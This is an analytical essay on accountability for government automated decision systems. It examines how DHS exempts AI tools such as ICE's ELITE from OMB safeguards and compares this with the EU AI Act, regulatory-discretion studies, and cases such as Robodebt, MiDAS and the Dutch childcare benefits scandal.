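An agency that does not want to explain itself has a reason to choose a pilot over a waiver, even if the tool and its risks are the same.

Homeland Security has relied heavily on exempting AI uses that are presumed to be high-impact. In January 2026 it exempted 46 uses and listed 51 as high-impact, so 47% of the combined total were exempt. FedScoop reported that many of the exempted uses were at ICE and CBP. Those two agencies do much of the department's law enforcement and face scanning, so they probably had more presumed high-impact uses to begin with. Proving that officials were laxer about immigrants would require comparing the number of exemptions at each agency with its number of presumed high-impact uses.

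### What counts as a "principal basis"

Whether AI is high-impact depends on whether its output is "a principal basis" for a decision, but OMB has not explained how important an output must be to meet this test. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* argues that the word "a" matters, because a decision can have several principal bases. If an officer gives equal weight to a risk score, a criminal record and an interview when deciding whether to detain someone, the score is an important reason for the decision but not the main one. An agency that reads the test as "the principal basis" could then exempt the score.

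Homeland Security was already reading the test narrowly under the Biden administration, when OMB used the same phrase to define AI that affects rights. The department first presumed that every immigration use of AI affected rights, then reversed that presumption for many of them. According to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* (2025), the share of the department's AI uses in the stricter categories fell from 33% to 20%. That was still above the 13% average at other agencies, though Homeland Security does more policing than most of them.

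In many of these cases, the department seems to have reasoned that a tool does not affect rights if a human reviews its output. Under OMB's 2025 memo, however, AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so human review alone does not exempt a tool. A footnote does allow AI to play a part in an important decision without being a principal basis for it. To exempt a tool on that ground, the agency has to show that the output does not weigh heavily in the reviewer's decision.

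CBP's surveillance towers show why this is hard to judge. The towers scan the border, distinguish people from animals and vehicles, and alert agents. In 2024 Homeland Security exempted the towers because an agent reviews each alert. The department now says the AI "merely alerts" agents to things it was trained to detect. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, objects that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go.

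Her point is strongest for tools that choose what people review. Suppose software ranks 10,000 addresses and shows officers the top 200, of which they reject 20. The officers make the final decision about those 200, but the software alone rules out the other 9,800, so the officers cannot correct any mistakes it makes about them.

The department classified both Mobile Fortify and Hurricane Score as high-impact, so Froude, who works for the legal group Democracy Forward, overstates her case when she writes that it has declined to classify its immigration enforcement tools that way. A tower that mistakes a cow for a person may do little harm, because the agent can look at the picture. The alert matters more when it correctly detects a person but doesn't show whether that person has done anything wrong.

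Human review may be a weak safeguard even where the reviewer sees every case. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty of them prohibit or restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, so adding a person can be enough to avoid the restriction. Green found that most research suggests people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies expect. They may defer to the software, for example, or override it when it is right. This is a reason to keep the tests and appeals even when a human is involved.

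An agency could measure how much an AI's output affects officers' decisions by giving two groups of officers the same past cases and showing the output to only one group. If the officers who saw a warning chose to investigate 60% of the people and those who did not chose 20%, the warning would clearly be an important basis for the decision, even if the officers believed they had decided independently.

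Officials also read the rules narrowly outside immigration. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes screening people for federal jobs. But the Office of Personnel Management said in August 2026 that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Job applicants generally have more ways to object than people facing deportation, so a general wish to use more AI must explain at least part of the trend.

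### ELITE

The data company Palantir built a tool for ICE called ELITE (Enhanced Lead Identification & Targeting for Enforcement). 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* described it in January 2026, using internal ICE material. The tool shows possible deportation targets on a map, with a dossier on each person and a "confidence score" for their current address. Some of the addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services. In *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026), five ICE officials said the app is standard on every deportation officer's phone. One said new recruits could use it before the agency had finished their background checks.

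ELITE is one of the 46 exempted uses. Homeland Security's inventory describes it as generative AI that helps officers extract information from documents such as warrants and criminal records. The department says the outputs are "limited to normalized address data" (addresses in a standard format) and are not a principal basis for any decision that significantly affects people.

That is plausible for some uses. If a judge has already ordered a man's deportation, officers arrest him because of that order, and the software only helps them find him. A wrong address could still bring armed officers to a stranger's door, but they should discover the mistake when they check who lives there.

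It is much less plausible when ICE uses ELITE to choose where to go. An ICE official testified in an Oregon case that officers would prefer a place with a "more dense population" to a house with one pin and a 10% likelihood that the person lives there. *Repression as a service* (Skinner, 2026), a critical blog post, quotes this testimony from 404 Media's reporting. The map and scores then help determine which neighbourhood ICE raids. Officers may stop people there who were never on the map, including citizens.

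Homeland Security might have a narrower defence if the AI only reads addresses out of documents, while ordinary software draws the map and calculates the scores. OMB's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so the inventory entry could be accurate about the AI but describe little of what the whole tool does. Even then, mistakes in the extracted addresses would end up on the map. Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026), in *From Records to Raids*, point out that the public does not know ELITE's exact data sources, accuracy or what human review it gets. Just Futures Law, an immigrant rights group, has sued ICE for records about its Palantir tools, according to 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE*.

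Because of the exemption, OMB's rules do not require ICE to test ELITE, assess its impact or offer an appeal. A separate federal privacy law would require ICE to notify people and let them verify their data before acting against them if ELITE counts as a "matching program." But Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues could not confirm that the law covers ELITE, and found no clear sign that anyone had received such a notice. Loftus adds that the government never published a legally required privacy assessment of the app.

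A stricter classification can lead an agency to test its AI more, as happened with Hurricane Score, ICE's retired tool for predicting who would abscond. Homeland Security classified the tool as affecting rights in 2024. Eric Hysen, who worked outside ICE as the department's chief AI officer at the time, reviewed it and found that ICE was not testing it enough for bias, according to Just Security. Further tests found no demographic bias, and ICE agreed to keep testing. The review did not address other risks, such as wrongly giving high scores to people who would have stayed.

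### Changes in the July inventory

Homeland Security reclassified several tools when it updated its inventory in July 2026, but explained only some of the changes. CBP had listed a tool called Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity as high-impact and filled in its safeguard fields, then removed it from the category without explanation and erased the entries, FedScoop reported. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology called this possibly the most troubling change, because CBP had done the work and then deleted the evidence.

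The department did explain why it had downgraded the Consular Consolidated Database, which immigration officers use to screen visa applications. It said the tool is an advanced search function and not a principal basis for any decision. That reason is questionable, because the tool uses face recognition to detect fraud, and a match could well influence an officer's decision. But the explanation gives lawyers and journalists a specific claim to check.

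The only tool to move up into the stricter category was Answer Engine, the airport screening tool whose appeal process was marked "not applicable". Homeland Security did publish information about most of its other safeguards. Because OMB requires appeals only "when appropriate", officials can leave out an appeal process without granting a waiver. Perhaps they thought no appeal was needed because travellers can already use a department programme to complain about repeated screening problems. If so, they could have named that programme, since OMB lets agencies adapt an existing process to cover AI. Bowman warned that mistakes could get somebody detained or stop them from travelling.

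ICE's licence-plate tool helps investigators spot patterns in vehicles' movements. The department had listed it as operational since September 2025, but in early 2026 ICE still had not finished the tool's impact assessment or independent evaluation, according to MeriTalk. By July, ICE had reclassified the tool as a pilot and removed every safeguard entry, again without giving a reason. Those entries had only listed the work as in progress.

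Relaxing the rules for a real pilot is reasonable because an agency cannot fully test a tool without trying it somewhere. OMB's conditions are meant to keep the trial small and short. The agency should also let people opt in and out when possible, and apply the minimum practices where practicable. ICE may have cut back its use of the licence-plate tool enough to meet these conditions. But if it only relabelled the tool as a pilot, drivers faced the same tool with fewer published safeguards. Drivers can hardly opt out of having a number plate, so limits on the pilot's size and length matter more than they would in a voluntary trial.

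### Waivers and missed deadlines

OMB allows a chief AI officer to waive a minimum practice for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this decision and must report it to OMB within 30 days.

Under a September 2026 directive, Homeland Security's chief AI officer can waive the department's internal AI rules, including its bans, Wilkinson reports. One of those bans covers improper large-scale surveillance and predictions of people's future behaviour. According to Bowman, the directive does not require the privacy or civil rights offices to review a waiver, does not require notice to Congress or the public, and sets no expiry date.

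OMB's reporting rules would still apply if the officer waived a minimum practice, but not if the officer waived one of the department's bans, because OMB's memo does not contain those bans. Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, but Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal think tank, doubts that this requirement will limit them much, because a capable officer can find a justification.

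The objections so far concern what the officer could do, not any waiver known to have been granted. But the stakes could be high. In the month the directive took effect, ICE awarded a $125 million contract for services that would let it monitor a million people and identify possible crime and fraud in advance. ICE says it will check any AI used under the contract against the directive.

The department's earlier use of exceptions gives some reason for concern. Under the Biden administration, it obtained one-year extensions for five systems that could not meet the rules in time. Two were commercial tools that CBP used to search or analyse social media. Just Security found no explanation in the inventory of why the systems had missed the deadline or why the department needed to keep using them.

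An agency can also miss a deadline without asking for an exception. OMB left each agency to decide whether its systems complied by April 2026, and Homeland Security did not publish its updated entries until July. OMB could ask for the department's records, but its memo does not provide for fines.

American courts rarely force an agency to punish somebody else for breaking the rules. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against states that executed people with drugs the agency had not approved for that purpose. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court ruled that courts should normally presume they cannot review a decision not to enforce the law, partly because agencies must choose how to spend limited resources. Congress can overcome that presumption by setting clear limits on an agency's discretion. OMB's memo is an internal instruction,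 not a law of that kind, so somebody scanned by an unassessed tool would probably find it even harder to make OMB enforce it.

### The way out of Europe's high-risk category

Article 6 of the EU AI Act also provides a way out for systems used for a listed purpose. A system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. It must also do one of four limited jobs:

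- carry out a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a human has already finished
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment that a listed use covers.

Software that sorts incoming documents might qualify for this exemption, for example, but a system that profiles people never does, even if a human makes the final decision. EU law defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal characteristics, including where a person is or goes, so a tool that scores how likely somebody is to live at an address would probably count. If a European border agency used a tool like ELITE for a listed purpose, the supplier would find it hard to claim the exemption.

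"Materially influencing" a decision is also a lower bar than being a principal basis for it. A risk score that regularly changes an officer's mind would meet the European test, even if other evidence mattered more.

The supplier makes the assessment itself and has a financial reason to decide that its product is exempt. It must write the assessment down before selling the system and show it to national authorities if they ask. Those authorities can overrule the assessment and fine a supplier that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. For police and border systems, the authority is usually the national data protection regulator, which is independent of the police.

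Europe and the United States have different gaps. An EU regulator can reject a supplier's reasons for claiming an exemption, but since the 2026 amendments the public database no longer has to include a summary of them. US agencies are supposed to publish their reasons for an exemption, but no independent regulator can overturn it. Nobody knows yet how well the European approach works, because the main high-risk duties have not taken effect.

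### When inspectors' judgement helps

Discretion can also make rules work better. Green points out that officials need some freedom to respond to individual circumstances, because a rigid rule may not suit an unusual case. OMB's list is also broad, so giving every tool on it the same full assessment could take staff away from the most dangerous tools.

The best evidence for discretion comes from pollution inspections in Gujarat, a state in western India. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report an experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator on 960 industrial plants. They doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. These plants complied only slightly more often than the others.

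Inspectors had been using their discretion to concentrate on the plants they expected to be dirtiest. Some of these got as many as ten visits a year, while half of all plants got fewer than one. Using a model based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections the regulator chose would cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) found that random visits were less likely to reach extreme polluters, who bore most of the costs of regulation.

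Random checks can still help a regulator learn how much each plant pollutes, since they include plants that nobody suspects. The regulator had poor information about this, and Duflo and colleagues concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions. An AI regulator could combine a small random sample with cases that inspectors choose.

The Gujarat result also offers only limited support for Homeland Security's exemptions. The Indian inspectors chose which plants to inspect most closely, but plants they seldom visited still had to obey the pollution limits. When Homeland Security exempts a tool, the minimum practices no longer apply to it, and the department has less reason to collect data that could show the exemption was a mistake. A closer equivalent would be to keep basic testing for all 97 tools but let officials decide which ones get the most thorough review.

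Total pollution can also fall while some people remain badly protected. Even if the half of the plants that inspectors rarely visited had been mostly in poor neighbourhoods, the inspectors might still have achieved the largest overall reduction.

Officials can use their discretion to help communities with heavy pollution and little protection. In 2021, EPA issued four memos on strengthening enforcement and clean-up in these communities. It later aimed to carry out half of its inspections in communities it considered overburdened. According to EPA's *Environmental Justice in Enforcement and Compliance Assurance*, it reached 53% in the 2024 fiscal year, and 61% of its new criminal cases were in such communities.

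These figures show that the agency met its target, but not that the communities got their fair share. If 60% of the plants that broke the law were in these communities, 53% of inspections would be too few. EPA was revising the screening tool it used to identify these communities, which could change the percentage even if inspectors went to the same places. State agencies, which do most of the inspecting, did not have to follow the same target.

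EPA ended the policy in March 2025, under the Trump administration, when it told its enforcement staff to stop taking environmental justice into account. It did not need a new law to do this, because the policy had rested on executive orders and internal memos. The residents who had benefited had no right to the extra inspections, so they had little basis for a legal challenge when the agency withdrew them.

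### When discretion hurts people who cannot object

Homeland Security's looser decisions affected travellers and drivers as well as immigrants, but people with more influence have other ways to respond. Air travellers, for example, can opt out of some face scans. New America notes that when the process proved confusing, a bipartisan group of senators complained on their behalf. People in a neighbourhood that ICE has picked from a map depend much more on formal checks, because they cannot opt out and, if they are not citizens, cannot vote against the officials responsible.

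Discretion is most dangerous to people who cannot contest AI safeguards when officials do not have to give a reason in writing. ELITE's critics could compare the department's explanation with sworn testimony about how officers used the tool, but they had no such explanation for the licence-plate tool's return to pilot status. Writing down a reason takes little effort, since an official who has considered the question should already have one.

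A published reason does little good if nobody outside the agency can reject it. By September 2026, eight months after 404 Media's report, Homeland Security still classed ELITE as not high-impact. An outside reviewer could have asked ICE how often officers chose a location because of the map, then required a test if the answer was "often". Green goes further and proposes that agencies be required to justify an algorithm with evidence and win approval in a democratic public review before using it.

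The last condition is that nobody has standing to challenge the decision. An immigrant may be able to contest an arrest, but winning would not necessarily change how the department classifies the software that led officers there. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone can challenge ELITE's classification. Congress could give that right to people affected by a tool or to organisations that represent them. Organisations would be especially important for people who do not know ICE used the tool or are afraid to come forward.

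It is still unclear whether officials use discretion more freely against people who lack these protections. Researchers could sort Homeland Security's 97 tools by whom they affect, then compare how often the department exempted the tools in each group and whether it explained why. The two downgrades in July do not fit a simple pattern, since the department gave its reasons for downgrading a tool used on visa applicants, who have very little power over it, but not for downgrading one used on travellers.

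## What changed when affected people gained a way to contest

If safeguards are weak because people cannot object, the safeguards should get stronger once people can. The best test would be to randomly give some people a way to object but not others. Researchers have done something close to this with pollution in China. For automated government systems, the evidence comes from a few scandals in which the people affected, or others acting for them, eventually won.

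### A randomised test in China

China's largest polluters must measure their emissions continuously, and the government publishes the hourly readings online next to the legal limits. By 2020 these rules covered 24,620 plants, which produced more than 75% of the country's industrial emissions. More than a third of them broke a limit in 2019. Regulators and the public could both see the violations, so a lack of information was not the main obstacle.

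Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2022), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, randomly assigned the plants to groups and checked their readings daily from May to December 2020. When a plant in the comparison group broke a limit, the researchers did nothing. When plants in some other groups did, volunteers recruited through environmental groups complained privately, by contacting the regulator or phoning the plant. For the rest, a volunteer posted the complaint on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and tagged the local environmental regulator. The public and private complaints had nearly the same wording.

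| Response to a violation | Share of plants | Days in violation, per 1,000 | Sulphur dioxide concentration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1/7 | About 9 | Baseline |
| Private complaint | 5/7 | About 7 | Small fall, not significant |
| Public complaint | 1/7 | Between 3 and 4 | 12.2% lower |

Public complaints cut violations by about 62%, and private ones cut them by about 24%. The researchers also paid a promotion company to add about ten likes and shares to half of the public posts, which would otherwise have averaged fewer than one. The extra attention raised the regulators' reply rate from about 16% to 22% and made a documented inspection over 60% more likely.

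Regulators had told the researchers that they tried to prevent public unrest, which several directors of local environmental bureaus had lost their jobs over. In the published version, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) add that public complaints seemed to make regulators care more about avoiding unrest and less about economic growth. This is good evidence for the political explanation, because officials had the same readings whichever way people complained. Compliance was also fairly cheap. The researchers accompanied a few inspections and saw that almost all large plants already had the necessary equipment but sometimes switched it off to save on running costs.

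Complaints about one plant could draw inspectors away from another and harm the people living near it. To check this, the researchers assigned 95% of plants to the complaint groups in some cities and 70% in others. Plants in the comparison group did not pollute significantly more in the cities with more complaints. Outdoor sulphur dioxide was about 3.5% lower in those cities, although that result is only weakly significant. The complaints do not seem to have simply shifted pollution from some plants to others, but there were no cities without complaints to compare with.

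The volunteers had more help than ordinary neighbours would, because they were trained and graduate students had verified each violation for them. Other citizens filed nearly 272,000 pollution complaints in the same months. Most were about smells or dirty water that people could not trace to a particular polluter, and only about 5,500 explicitly concerned violations by these plants. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what well-equipped proxies can achieve than of what residents can do alone. A welfare agency that gets a complaint about its own software also has to admit a mistake, which the Chinese regulators did not have to do.

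### Robodebt in Australia

From about July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to claim money back from current and former benefit recipients. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight. The system took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the period the employer had reported, often a whole year, and compared the result with what the person had declared.

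Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging her income over the year makes it look as if she earned A$500 every fortnight, including the 13 in which she correctly reported no income. If every dollar of income reduces the benefit by 50 cents, she appears to owe A$3,250.

She could disprove the debt with payslips, but the department might ask about work from five years earlier, and it had told people on its website to keep payslips for only six months. These details come from the overview by the Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to demand documents, which Tasmanian Times reprinted in *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). Officials left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. Some letters went to old addresses, and only about 40% of people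 made contact in the 2015 trials. If someone did not reply, the system could raise the debt anyway and add a 10% penalty.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

Some people challenged their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal and won, because average income can't prove what somebody earned in a particular fortnight. The department followed the tribunal's instructions in each case but kept averaging other people's income. First-level hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish its decisions, according to *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, a judge's speech on the Federal Court of Australia's website. The next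 person to appeal would therefore have had trouble finding the earlier rulings.

An appeal would have made the cases public. By not appealing, the government avoided what the commission called "the adverse publicity which would certainly have followed", as quoted in The Canberra Times article *Like reading your own obituary*.

Publicity about individual cases did not stop Robodebt either. By January 2017, newspapers and social media were full of stories about wrong debts. Ministers replied that they were recovering taxpayers' money from the undeserving. One minister, Alan Tudge, used information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the commission called an abuse of power. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, also investigated the scheme. Officials gave him a false explanation of their legal advice, and ministers then cited his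 2017 report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

Publicity may have worked in China but failed in Australia because Chinese regulators feared public attention, while Australian ministers had promised to be tough on welfare cheats and could expect many voters to approve.

Robodebt ended after two women, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019 with help from Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service. The department recalculated Masterton's debt as zero, hoping to end her case without a ruling. But the case prompted government lawyers to ask the Solicitor-General for his opinion, and in September he advised that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone. It then settled Amato's case, and the court declared that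 averaged income was not enough to establish a debt.

Other recipients began a class action on the day of the government's announcement. The government agreed to refund about A$746 million, and in 2021 the court approved a settlement worth another A$112 million. In 2022 a new government set up the Royal Commission, which made public thousands of documents, including many that the class action's lawyers had never seen. The documents supported a more serious claim, that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

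Two members of the class action used that evidence to challenge the first settlement. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay A$475 million more in compensation. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland said in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* that this would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history if the court approved it. The court approved it on 23 June 2026.

Omni Bridgeway, a company that pays for lawsuits in return for a share of the proceeds, put about A$5.9 million into the new case and received A$35 million. The judge accepted that probably no other funder would have taken it on. Only about a third of the people covered by the settlement registered for it, possibly because many of them struggle with official processes. The administrator expects to pay the last individually assessed claims by July 2028, 13 years after Robodebt began.

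### What Australia has changed since

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions. Under it, agencies would tell the public when they use automation, explain it in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. The commission also recommended a body with power to audit the systems, and a tribunal that would publish important first-level rulings on social security. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, some only in principle.

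Several of the changes to appeals have been made. The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal in October 2024, and its Guidance and Appeals Panel decides cases with wide implications and publishes its rulings. A department would find these rulings harder to ignore than a series of unpublished losses, but they help only if the right cases reach the panel. The government has also revived the Administrative Review Council, which advises on how people can challenge official decisions.

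Rules for automation have moved more slowly. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) tells officials that a system needs express authority in the legislation under which it makes decisions. This could catch a scheme with no legal basis before it starts, but Parliament can still authorise a system that makes many mistakes. The general framework still did not exist when independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) in September 2026. The government said it was still consulting on its own version, according to *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), an article on her website. It had already finished a public consultation in January 2025.

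Meanwhile, the government decided to restart another automated welfare system, the targeted compliance framework, which penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Officials had suspended its harshest penalties in stages, starting more than two years earlier, because of software errors and failures to apply the law correctly. In October, Brookes (2026) reported in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that the department planned to resume some of these penalties the following week. The department said it was making the necessary software changes and improving staff guidance, but welfare advocates said it had not shown that it had fixed the problems. The Robodebt victories ended one method of calculating debts but did not give people in other automated systems the protections the commission had recommended.

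### MiDAS in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. By August 2015 it had flagged more than 50,000 potential fraud cases, and a first state review found that 93% were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* specifies that the 93% applied to findings no human had reviewed, so it is not the error rate for all 50,000. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) reports that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused.

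The agency took money from people's wages and tax refunds, and its MiDAS system automatically added large penalties. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given many of the people it accused adequate notice, which prevented timely appeals, as Open Minds reported in *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). MiDAS also went back six years, so some letters concerned benefits claimed as long ago as 2007.

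People who did appeal usually won. The auditor found that only 8% of appeals ended with a confirmed finding of fraud. These results could have been an early sign to the agency that something was wrong, though people with strong cases may have been more likely to appeal.

Two lawsuits produced the main remedies. The United Auto Workers union and the Sugar Law Center, a legal non-profit, helped bring one of them, which the state settled in 2017. Under the settlement, people did not each need to win an appeal to have their fraud findings reversed. A lawyer in the case, quoted by InsuranceNewsNet, expected reversals for more than 35,000 people and refunds for many of them.

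The other lawsuit, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, began in 2015 and sought compensation because the state had seized property without a fair procedure. The state fought it until Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that victims could claim money for the violation of their rights. The state agreed to pay $20 million that October, and a judge gave final approval 15 months later, Bridge Michigan (2024) reported.

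The settlement covered only people who had lost money on or after 9 March 2015, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. That cutoff was six months before the lead plaintiffs filed their case on 9 September, because people had only six months to sue the state. Someone whose wages the agency seized in 2014 could get a refund but no share of the $20 million, even though poor notice had made it hard to object at the time.

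Michigan's legislature later barred the agency from finding fraud solely because a computer had spotted a discrepancy, and required an employee to examine the facts first. The rule addresses the failure the state admitted, and the agency cannot drop it on its own because it is in a statute. But it is unclear how carefully employees check each case.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Until 2019, the Dutch tax authority demanded that tens of thousands of parents repay childcare benefits, often because of minor mistakes. It used a model that scored applications for the risk of error or fraud, and staff checked those with high scores. For several years, the score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Many of the parents were poor or had an immigrant background.

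If staff found a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, they could demand back a whole year's benefits, so some families owed tens of thousands of euros. The software helped decide whom staff checked, but this all-or-nothing policy came from how officials interpreted the law.

Parents went to court, but the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court for such cases, accepted the officials' interpretation until October 2019. The tax authority also withheld documents that parents needed to argue their cases. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of more than 200 families and recommended compensation, but most did not get it at the time.

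Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for many of the families, kept pressing for their files. Journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws uncovered what officials had known. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, repeatedly questioned ministers, even though Omtzigt's own party was in government. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and it blamed legislators and judges as well as ministers and officials. The government resigned the next month. It had promised each victim at least €30,000, but working out the full damages took years longer.

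In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority stopped using the model. The government opened a public register of algorithms in 2022 and gave the regulator a new role coordinating algorithm oversight in 2023. When the register opened, agencies had no general legal duty to list their systems, so it depended on their willingness to report them.

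### Britain's immigration exemption

The British case was about access to records, which people often need before they can challenge a decision. Data protection law normally lets people see the information an organisation holds about them. But the Data Protection Act 2018 allowed the Home Office, which runs the immigration system, to refuse if disclosure was likely to harm immigration control. The litigation revealed early on that the Home Office had used this exemption in about 60% of requests.

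An immigrant who received an incomplete file could complain, but could not point to a mistake in a page the Home Office had withheld. The Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, and the3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, challenged the exemption itself. They lost in the High Court in 2019 but won in the Court of Appeal in 2021, because the Act lacked the specific safeguards that data protection law requires.

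In 2022 the government added safeguards but left much of the detail to a Home Office policy. The groups sued again, and the High Court ruled in 2023 that the new version was also unlawful. The Court of Appeal agreed. Regulations that took effect in March 2024 require officials to consider each request separately, weigh the person's rights and vulnerability against the risk to immigration control, and record their reasons. They must normally tell the person that they have used the exemption.

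Immigrants therefore have stronger rights on paper than they did in 2018, although the exemption remains. Winning these rights took two rounds of litigation, because the government's first response would have left important protections under the Home Office's control. If the groups had run out of money after 2021, that weaker version might still be in force.

### Why individual appeals were not enough

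In Australia and Michigan, people could win an appeal without making the system safer for the next person. A successful claimant had no reason to keep fighting and no power to make the agency recheck everyone else's case. The government could also end a case that threatened the whole system by giving in, at little cost, as it tried to do with Masterton.

The people who changed the systems could keep pressing for changes after one case was resolved. They included a union, a legal aid service, campaign groups, journalists and members of parliament. Organisations also brought the successful case against SyRI, the Dutch system that screened poor neighbourhoods for fraud. Like the parents and attorneys general who act for children, these people and organisations had resources or authority that most of the people affected lacked.

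People contesting a decision needed records as well as money. The Robodebt lawyers won far more once the Royal Commission had made officials' documents public. The commission came only after a change of government, so campaigners elsewhere should not count on the same help.

Help also came late, although agencies often stopped the harmful practice years before they compensated people for it.

| Case | Harm began | Practice ended or changed | Compensation |
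| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robodebt | 2015 | 2019 | Settlements approved in 2021 and 2026 |
| MiDAS | 2013 | 2015 | Settlement approved in 2024 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Mid-2000s | 2019 | General payments promised in 2020 |
| British immigration exemption | 2018 | 2024 | No general scheme |

Delay weakens the financial reason to provide safeguards, even when the eventual compensation is large. Australia's refunds and settlements come to as much as A$1.33 billion, compared with the A$751 million it recovered through Robodebt. But the ministers who started the scheme wanted savings in their own budgets, and a later government is paying most of the compensation. An operator that expects to pay only for errors people successfully contest has even less financial reason to prevent errors if someone else will pay for them ten years later.

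The new safeguards seem most secure where a court ruling or statute limits what officials can do. Legislators can repeal a statute, but they have to do so in public. Michigan's agency cannot legally return to fully automatic fraud findings, and the Home Office cannot replace the 2024 regulations with an internal policy. Australia's promised framework was not legally binding because Parliament had not passed it.

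These cases give less reason for hope about people with no political voice. Most of the Australians and Americans affected could vote, as could many of the Dutch parents. The British case mainly concerned noncitizens, who won better procedures but no general compensation. That difference may be due to the kind of lawsuit rather than the victims' status, and four cases are too few to tell.

### The scandals nobody knows about

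Known scandals are a biased sample because somebody had to expose them. Suppose 100 systems make equally serious mistakes about people with little power, and campaigners discover and defeat ten of them. A researcher who studies only those ten will find that the victims always win. The other 90 may leave no court judgments or newspaper articles.

The known cases may also have been unusually easy to prove. MiDAS was wrong in the great majority of its unreviewed findings, and Robodebt relied on a calculation that could not establish a debt. A system that wrongly refused 5% of applicants, for reasons nobody could see, might harm just as many people but be harder to challenge in court.

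It is also hard to know what caused the improvements. MiDAS stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015, a month before the *Bauserman* lawsuit began, so the lawsuit cannot have been the cause. The union's case had started earlier that year and may have contributed, but the agency could also have reacted to its own evidence of errors.

Buntaine and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on complaints about pollution, but no published experiment seems to have randomised people's ability to contest an AI system. A benefits agency with many local offices could fund independent advocates at half of them, chosen at random. Researchers would then recheck a random sample of decisions at every office. Error rates among people who never appealed should fall if pressure from the advocates led to better safeguards, and stay the same if the advocates only helped individual clients.

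The experiment would work best where each office sets its own checks. If all the offices used the same software, a successful challenge at one could improve decisions at all of them, and comparing the offices would not reveal the effect.
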